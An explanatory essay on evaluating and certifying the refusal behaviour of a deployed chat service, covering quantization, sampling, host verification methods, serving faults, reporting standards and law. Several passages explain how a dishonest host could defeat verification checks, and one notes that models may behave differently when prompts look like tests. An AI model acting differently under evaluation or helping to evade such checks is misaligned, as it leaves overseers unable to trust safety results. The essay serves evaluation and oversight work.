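If the effects of the changes added up, evaluators could test each change separately instead of testing every combination. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested this for two changes. They ran nine chat models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies from 161 of the 162 combinations of model, precision and temperature.

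The attack success rate stayed the same or fell in the 4-bit builds of seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures often changed the average only modestly, but they made individual decisions much less stable, with up to 53.0% flipping at temperature 1.

Quantization and sampling mostly didn't reinforce each other. Prasad and Pal's interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means that the combined damage was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This is good evidence against a general rule that the two changes multiply each other's harm.

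An average close to zero over many prompts and models doesn't rule out rounding and sampling combining badly in one build. Suppose that, on some prompt, the 16-bit model and the 4-bit build both always refuse under greedy decoding, but at temperature 0.7 the 16-bit model complies 2% of the time and the 4-bit build 30%. Adding the separate effects of rounding and sampling predicts 2% for the combination, which is 28 points too low. The study also had no selection step, and its 4-bit results apply only to AWQ.

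Software faults are another reason to test the whole service. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same build lost much less accuracy in another library, so the researchers suspected a bug in vLLM. Testing only in that other library would have missed a failure that every user of the vLLM service would have encountered.

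### A test for Fernhill

Fernhill caps the harm rate at 5% and sets a margin of 1.5 percentage points for the shift. Two policies that each fail on about 2% of prompts can differ on at most 4% of them, and with 4% churn the formula gives about 1,520 prompts. Fernhill rounds this up to 1,600 and draws the prompts from requests a housing assistant might receive, including jailbreaks and requests in every language its tenants use. It adds 1,000 harmless questions, some of which sound alarming, such as how to get into a flat after losing the key.

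| Policy | Harmful requests | Harmless questions | Replies to each harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model, greedy decoding | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 8-bit build, greedy decoding | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Complete service | 1,600 | 1,000 | 10 |

All three use the same 1,024-token limit. Whenever the judge gives different labels to a pair of first replies from the 16-bit model and the service, people label both replies. They also label a random sample of the rest from each policy.

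Suppose the 16-bit model fulfils 32 of the 1,600 harmful requests and the service's first replies fulfil 44. Only the 16-bit model complies on 14 prompts, and only the service complies on 26. The shift is +0.75 points and the churn is 2.5%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.08, and the 90% interval for the shift runs from 0.1 to 1.4 points. The service is probably a little worse than the model Fernhill tested originally, but by less than the margin. The service's harm rate is 2.75%, with an upper limit of about 3.5%, so it stays below the ceiling.

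Fernhill uses the ten replies to each prompt to measure the risk from users who retry. If 64 prompts produce at least one harmful reply among their ten, the average risk is 4%, with an upper limit of about 4.9%, just under the 5% that Fernhill accepts for ten attempts. To show that a single prompt meets the same standard, Fernhill would need about 590 replies to that prompt, none of them harmful, so it can do this only for the few requests it fears most.

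If the service had failed, Fernhill would have to repair it and test it again on new prompts. Retesting on the original prompts would overstate how well the repair works, because the repair would have been chosen to fix failures on those prompts.

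## Checking that the production service runs the policy that was tested

Fernhill's test result applies only to the service that Fernhill tested. If Fernhill now pays a hosting company to run that service, the host could install a different 4-bit build or start rounding the cache without telling anyone. Tenants would then be using a service that Fernhill hasn't tested.

Unannounced changes seem to be common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (each one model from one provider) every hour. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at this rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing within six months of a safety test. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. Lambda and Nebius AI told the researchers they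 couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Some changes may be harmless. In one case, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

Token-DiFR, a method from *DiFR*, checks replies after the host has sent them. It makes use of the way engines such as vLLM sample. At each position, the engine draws a random number g_i for every token i and picks the token with the highest total

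z_i + T·g_i,

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. They come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed and sampling code can reproduce them. The check has five steps:

1. The host generates a reply using an agreed seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single run.
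3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to the scores and finds the token that the reference would have chosen.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the host's token from the total of the reference's token. The gap is zero if both chose the same token. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few tokens can't dominate the result.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those of known configurations, both correct and faulty.

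In the burglary example, "I" has a score of 2 and "Sure" has a score of 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.9. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the reference picks "I". A 4-bit build that scores the two tokens at 1.9 and 0.3 gets totals of 2.0 and 2.2 and picks "Sure". The reference totals differ by 0.2, so ordinary rounding might explain the mismatch. If the random number for "Sure" had been −0.5 and the host had still returned "Sure", the reference totals would have differed by 2.6, which rounding would be much less likely to explain.

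With a correctly configured host, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Even a faulty host usually picks the same token as the reference, so the verifier needs many tokens to detect a fault. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty service has a higher average gap than a batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

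| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change is hard to detect here because the correct batches came from several hardware setups, and rounding differences between them hid it. When the verifier used the same GPU type and engine as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

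A simpler check averages the log-probabilities that the reference gives to the host's tokens. It needs no seed, but it can take 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization. A dishonest host can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit build until the average looks right, whereas Token-DiFR still detected a build adjusted this way.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The host also has to accept seeds and disclose its sampling code. For Fernhill's service, the host would have to keep all four candidate replies, because the selected reply alone doesn't show how the other three were generated. The draft model is a further obstacle, because *DiFR* outlines but doesn't test a version for speculative decoding, in which the host also records whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end.

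Greedy requests don't need a seed, because the verifier only has to check whether each token was the reference's top choice. But they can't reveal a wrong temperature, and a dishonest host could run the correct model only for greedy requests.

### An audit of five public providers

In November 2025, *DiFR* used greedy requests to audit five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. It sent each company 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens of that company's replies on a 16-bit reference. For comparison, it measured the gaps for its own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit setups.

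Groq scored between the 16-bit setup and the one with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. Silicon Flow, which advertised 8-bit weights, scored close to the 8-bit build. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not that it is worse. A different template can make a model refuse more or less often, and the average gap is positive in both cases. A low score doesn't prove that refusals are unchanged, because the average weights every token in a reply equally, although the first may decide whether the model refuses. If the replayed prompts are all harmless, the score is also weak evidence of how the service handles harmful ones.

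### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a reference. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. If both collections come from the same distribution, a mixed pair of replies should agree as often as a pair from one collection. The test statistic is

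(average agreement within the reference) + (average agreement within the service) − 2 · (average agreement between them).

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two service replies at 16, and a mixed pair at 11. The statistic is 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two collections many times and recalculates the statistic after each shuffle.

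The test detected quantization, watermarking and similar changes with a median probability of 77%, using 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 did. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

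Passing the test doesn't prove that a host runs the original weights. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. The statistic is also a poor measure of quality, since on a programming benchmark it explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints.

Other methods compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which makes frequent checks affordable. The log-probability method from the study of 189 endpoints sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities for the reply's first token. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

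Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes using only the service's output. They look for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place at temperature zero, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the service then always returns the same token. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together's changelog confirmed one of these changes. Together had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters, which a safety test of Mistral-7B would not have covered.

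| Method | Access needed | Output tokens | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR with sampling | Weights, seeds and sampling code | 300 to 10,000 | That the host treats seeded requests like any others |
| Token-DiFR with greedy requests | Weights | About 500,000 per provider in the audit | That the host treats greedy and sampled requests alike |
| Comparing collections of replies | Reference replies | About 12,500 from each side | That the host doesn't recognize the test prompts |
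| Tracking log-probabilities | Probabilities from the service | About 20 | That the service was correct at the start and reports real probabilities |
| Tracking tied prompts | Temperature at or near zero | 15, after a baseline of 250 | That the service was correct at the start |

Cryptographic proofs would require much less trust, but they are far too slow. According to *DiFR*, one system needs about 2,600 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

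### Faults that ordinary tests missed

Serving faults can last for weeks, even at a company that runs its own model. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater impact in the last week. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. One bug that summer kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters. At the peak, faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

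In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in internal use or evaluations.

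The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that starts a new conversation for every prompt would never trigger it. It also got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The programming interface (API) was unaffected, so an evaluator who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong.

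Open-weight models have similar problems at other companies. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, received reports of odd benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts' services.

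Moonshot published a set of checks for hosts. The checks take about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers and cover sampling settings, images, tool use, programming and long mathematical answers. Moonshot included the long answers because short benchmarks can miss cache bugs and damage from quantization. None of the checks measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Other faults affect safety directly. In July 2025, a code update brought back old instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, for 16 hours. The Grok team later apologized for the bot's "horrific behavior" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). A filter can also be missing from one part of a service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on its human-feedback platforms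 from May 2025 to April 2026, though a test on any other route would have found them working.

### A monitoring routine

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that ordinary monitoring tracks response times and error rates. Both can look normal while a model stops refusing, so Fernhill also needs checks that compare the production service with the one that passed its safety test. If Fernhill replayed replies on the original 16-bit model instead, the 4-bit service would look faulty even when it was running correctly.

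| How often | Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | Log every field of the record, including file hashes, and compare it with the tested version | Configuration changes that the host records |
| Every hour | Send a few fixed prompts and record the first token | Changes to the weights or engine |
| Every day | Send greedy requests and replay 10,000 tokens on the tested build | A wrong build, template or cache format |
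| Every week | Send 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests through the complete service | Large changes in refusals |

The host writes the log, so the replay provides an independent check on it. The probes have to take the same route as tenants' questions, and some should continue old conversations. Fernhill should also keep the same hourly prompts when the model changes, so it can compare results before and after. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, whereas tied prompts have to be found separately for each model.

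Hourly checks need a strict alarm threshold, because a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check would give Fernhill about 88 false alarms a year. Repeated runs on the healthy service show how much the results normally vary.

The weekly requests can reveal a collapse in refusals but will usually miss a small decline. Fernhill's service fulfilled 2.75% of harmful requests in the full test, so it should fulfil about 5 or 6 of the 200. An alarm set to go off at 12 or more fulfilled requests would go off by chance in about one week in 100. It would catch a rise to 10% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 5% only about 30% of the time.

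Fernhill should run the full safety test again before the host changes the checkpoint, build, cache format, template, system prompt, sampling settings, selection step or filters. After an engine or hardware update, it can start with the replay and the weekly requests, and run the full test if either result is outside its normal range. If an alarm goes off and the log shows no change, Fernhill should treat the service as a new policy until the host finds the cause. Reports from tenants should also trigger an investigation, even when every automatic check looks normal, because users noticed the Claude Code problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them.

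## Writing down which policy an evaluation certifies

Fernhill now has a test result and a way to notice when its service changes. Suppose a housing association wants to offer the assistant to its tenants and sees only what Fernhill writes about the test. "Our assistant handled 97% of harmful requests safely" would be true, but the association couldn't tell whether the figure covers the version it would get, tenants who ask repeatedly, or next month's update.

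### The form of the claim

A claim that other people can rely on fits into one sentence: this behaviour, on prompts like these, occurs at no more than this rate, with this confidence, under this policy or set of policies, until one of these changes occurs. In symbols, for a set of policies S and a population of prompts X, the evaluator claims that

E[π(H|x)] ≤ r for every π in S, with x drawn from X,

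where H is the set of replies that the judge labels harmful. At 95% confidence, the method that produced r would give a limit that is too low in at most 5% of repeated tests.

The behaviour needs a precise definition, because Fernhill's harm rate is 2.75% when counting one reply per request and 4% when counting requests that get at least one harmful reply in ten. In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the EU issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which advises evaluators to document how they combine several replies into one score.

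Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The policy is the same in both cases, but the test prompts no longer represent real ones. The Network advises evaluators to report any replies in which a model mentions being tested, and warns that a model can behave differently in tests without saying so. A certificate should therefore describe where the prompts came from and how closely they resemble real requests.

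The rate needs an interval. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a score of 83 out of 100 questions has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That interval describes the scores to expect on similar questions, so it means little unless the evaluator says what kind of questions the test used.

The last part of the claim, the list of changes, should include upgrades that look like improvements, because a checkpoint's certificate doesn't cover a more capable successor. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly.

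### One policy, a range, or everything a user can do

The set S can contain a single policy. Fernhill's test covers one build at temperature 0.7 with four candidates, and the result applies only to that configuration. A claim about one policy is the easiest to support, and it suits services that don't let users change settings.

A service that lets users choose the temperature needs a claim about a range, and the claim has to hold at the worst point. Testing the two ends may not find it. Suppose that at temperature 1 a reply opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 9% of the time. Another 10,000 tokens, all of which lead to nonsense, share the remaining 1% equally. With no cut-off for improbable tokens, the formula for temperature gives these probabilities:

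| Temperature | Refusal | Compliance | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 75.1% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.7% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 2.7% | 88.9% |

An evaluator who tested only greedy decoding and temperature 2 would report a compliance rate of at most 2.7%, less than a quarter of the rate at temperature 1.25. As the temperature rises from zero, probability shifts from the refusal to "Sure". At higher temperatures, it shifts from both to the nonsense tokens.

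Testing several temperatures in between makes it harder to miss the peak. The evaluator can calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit at each one and report the highest. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the highest limit can be too low only if the limit at the worst tested temperature is also too low. The reported limit covers only the temperatures tested. The rate normally changes smoothly with temperature, but a top-p cut-off can make it jump when a token crosses the threshold.

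No build lies between two others. Two 4-bit builds of one model can shift its compliance in opposite directions, so an evaluator can certify a list of named builds but not "any 4-bit build". The number of policies to test also grows quickly. Five temperatures, three builds and two system prompts make 30 policies, which require 48,000 harmful requests at 1,600 per policy.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can choose any temperature and build, and they can retrain the model. Retraining on only ten examples removed most of Llama-2's refusals. A refusal rate therefore applies only to users who don't change the model or its settings. For other users, the evaluator can instead make a claim about ability, by reporting the highest score the model reached on specified dangerous tasks with its refusals removed and after a serious effort to get its best performance.

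McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, stress that reporting on dangerous abilities is especially important for open-weight models, because developers often can't reverse a release. They also warn that testing a model with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Even a claim about what a model can do depends on how hard the evaluator tried, so the evaluator should list the methods and budget used.

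### What the reporting standards cover

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its checklist includes the exact model versions tested, the safety mitigations active during the test, the methods used to elicit the model's full ability, results under alternative conditions, and the findings that would prove the conclusion wrong. The checklist has no separate item for numerical precision or serving software.

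The Network's document recommends a record closer to the one Fernhill keeps. It advises evaluators to document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k, and to record the reasoning effort, the provider, any known serving details and whether safeguards were on. It also warns that quantization, engine bugs, wrong chat templates or a provider's changes can degrade a model in ways hard to see in average scores.

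The suggested safeguard against this is weak. It has evaluators check on an "exploratory set" that results roughly match published scores, but the document's example set has two to five items. A build whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four of five items right about a third of the time. The document also doesn't cover refusal tests or propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Fernhill can borrow the document's list of settings but needs its own rules for the harm test.

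The US standards agency covers similar ground in NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the guide as an initial public draft, released in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft, since the Network's July document cites that version and an early December list of updates from NIST shows no final one, although the list omits the draft too. The guide's practices include reporting "qualified claims". The Princeton researchers want those qualifications to include a warning that a single run doesn't establish reliability, and a statement of whether a person will check the system's work.

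*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a separate NIST draft, shows why it is difficult to write standards for deployed policies. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters only. Amironesei and Dunietz exclude guardrail classifiers and other components because they found no principled way to include some without documenting the entire system. Their template requires enough information to tell whether a given model is the documented one. A cryptographic signature of the file is optional, as is a description of any earlier model that the developer distilled or fine-tuned to make this one.

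By that definition, Fernhill's 4-bit build at temperature 0.7 and the same build under greedy decoding are one model, though they are two policies. But the draft lets anyone write a "profile" that adds compulsory fields. A trade body could write one for chat services that requires the sampling settings, cache format, selection step and acceptance rule.

### What published reports contain

Reports have often left out basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results and flags missing information, so that evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The paper applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, grouped by model, benchmark and metric. Of these groups, 93.9% had no reported temperature, 95.6% had no reported maximum reply length, and 96.5% lacked at least one field from a minimal list for repeating the test.

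For ordinary benchmarks, that minimal list contains only the temperature and the maximum length, so a result could pass this check without mentioning the build, engine or hardware. Some evaluators may have recorded settings that the collected sources don't show, so the figures cover only what readers can find. Developers and independent evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For those pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the independent entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

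The gaps matter because organizations often get different scores. Of 181 groups with results from several organizations, 94 had scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the model, the service or the test caused the difference.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three detailed developer reports against STREAM. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The table counts the criteria that each report met at least partly for its best-documented test.

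| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

None of the three gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would overturn its conclusions. Reed and colleagues also show how one detail of the procedure, the question format of a virology test, hid an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, using an easier format with a single correct choice per question. When the test's makers required every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

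In more recent launches, the tested model can also differ from the released one, as with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A claim in the form proposed here would name Mythos 5 as the evaluated policy and label any extension of the results to Fable 5 as an inference. It would exclude requests that a classifier sends to Opus 4.8, unless a separate test covered them.

### Modified models in law

Laws in California and New York require some disclosure, mainly from developers of the largest models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definitions. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that closely tracks California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes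 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

The amended act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, developers must also explain how they determine when a modification is large enough to require disclosure. Whether a developer's own 4-bit build needs a new report therefore depends largely on criteria that the developer writes. A criterion based on benchmark scores would miss builds that refuse less often but keep their quality.

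The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered student models distilled from the largest models if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million, JD Supra reported. The final version uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the 10^26 threshold, a student trained with much less computing would no longer count as a frontier model merely because its teacher does.

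Companies that only host, deploy or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Fernhill and its host are both outside it. In a memo on the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor also anticipates incidents with models that unaffiliated third parties have modified. A developer who reports such an incident may describe the limits of its knowledge. That is reasonable, but the law may therefore leave nobody responsible for testing the build that users get.

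In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules apply from August 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the Network, the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results should carry over from test conditions to real ones.

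The code also calls for independent external evaluators, but a developer can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison is based on benchmark performance and characteristics such as architecture. A quantized build has the same architecture as the original model and often nearly the same scores. If developers compared nothing else, the exemption could cover some of the builds that most need a new refusal test.

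### Three objections

The most common practical objection is that few companies could afford to run a full test on 30 policies, let alone repeat it after every update. But not every change needs a full test. A proof can cover a new draft model, and a bound can cover some changes to the selection step. For changes that will probably do no harm, Fernhill can start with a smaller test.

Suppose Fernhill first sends 400 new harmful requests. It renews its claim about the average harm rate if at most 11 replies are harmful, because the 97.5% upper limit is then just under 5%. Otherwise it sends 1,600 more and applies the same confidence level. Each stage wrongly passes a service at or above the ceiling at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined error rate is at most 5%. A service with a true rate of 2.75% passes the first stage about 58% of the time, so Fernhill needs about 1,070 requests on average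 instead of 1,600. The saving is modest, and the short test doesn't renew the claim about repeated attempts.

Developers can't answer for builds made by strangers, and a certificate shouldn't imply that they can. A developer can certify and sign the original checkpoint and perhaps a few official builds. A host that runs one of those files can use the signature to show that it has the tested weights, then test its own settings. Anyone who converts the file creates a new build without a valid signature, and whoever wants to make a safety claim about that build has to test it. A developer could make this testing easier by giving hosts a standard refusal test, much as Moonshot gives them checks for accuracy.

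Companies also object that a detailed record reveals trade secrets, such as how a host makes its service cheap. The Canadian government's guidance distinguishes what evaluators tell the public, what they tell trusted bodies and what they tell the developer. McCaslin and colleagues similarly propose that a developer give sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. A host could show Fernhill's evaluator the full record and publish only a hash, a short code that changes if any field does. The host should first add a long random number to the record, or a competitor could hash likely configurations until one matched.

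Some of the test prompts also need to stay confidential, because published jailbreaks help attackers and published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Readers who can't see the prompts have to trust the evaluator, who should disclose any ties to the company. Customers also need to know when a change means the certificate no longer applies, even if they don't learn which field changed.

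### Fernhill's certificate

Fernhill can now write its claim by specifying the behaviour, the prompts and the policy. The behaviour is a harmful reply of up to 1,024 tokens, as labelled by the named judge with human checks. The prompts are a random sample of the requests, jailbreaks and languages expected from tenants. The policy is the complete service described in the attached record. Suppose the service also needlessly refused 31 of the 1,000 harmless questions in the same test.

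| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3.5% of harmful requests get a harmful reply | 44 of 1,600 | Tested |
| The harm rate is within 1.5 points of the original 16-bit model's under greedy decoding | 90% interval for the shift from 0.1 to 1.4 points | Tested |
| Ten attempts at the same harmful request succeed at least once for at most 4.9% of requests | 64 of 1,600 | Tested |
| Twenty attempts succeed at least once for at most 9.8% | Twice the limit for ten | Bounded |
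| At most 4.2% of harmless questions get a refusal | 31 of 1,000 | Tested |
| A different draft model leaves the distribution of replies unchanged | Theorem for the strict acceptance rule with exact arithmetic | Proved |
| The engine applies that rule correctly | Token frequencies with and without the draft model | Tested |

Each limit in the table holds with 95% confidence on its own. Four of the lines are statistical claims about harm or refusals, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. For 95% confidence in all four together, Fernhill would have to calculate each limit at a higher confidence level, which would put the limit for ten attempts at about 5.2%, slightly above the 5% ceiling. Fernhill should either say that the confidence applies to each line separately or test more prompts.

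The certificate also has to state which changes would invalidate it. A single change can invalidate one of its limits but not another, as happens when the number of candidate replies goes from four to five. A random four of the five candidates will include the overall winner four times in five, and that reply then also wins among the four. So if the scoring model rates each reply on its own, no reply can be more than 1.25 times as likely with five candidates as with four. The limit on the average harm rate rises from 3.5% to 4.4%, which is still acceptable, but the limit for ten attempts rises from 4.9% to 6.1%, which is too high.

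| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New draft model, same acceptance rule | All lines stand after a check of the implementation |
| Five candidates instead of four | The average limit becomes 4.4%; repeated attempts need a new test |
| Engine or hardware update | Replay check and 400-request test; a full test if either fails |
| New checkpoint, build, cache format, template, system prompt, sampling setting, scoring model or filter | Full test before release |
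| New language, group of users or jailbreak method | The policy is the same, but the lines don't cover the new prompts until Fernhill tests them |
| Alarm without a known cause | Certificate suspended |
| Six months without any of these | Full test with new prompts |

After an engine update, the short test covers only the average harm rate. If the replay looks normal, Fernhill may reasonably assume that the other rates haven't changed, but the certificate should mark the lines for those rates "assumed" until the next full test.
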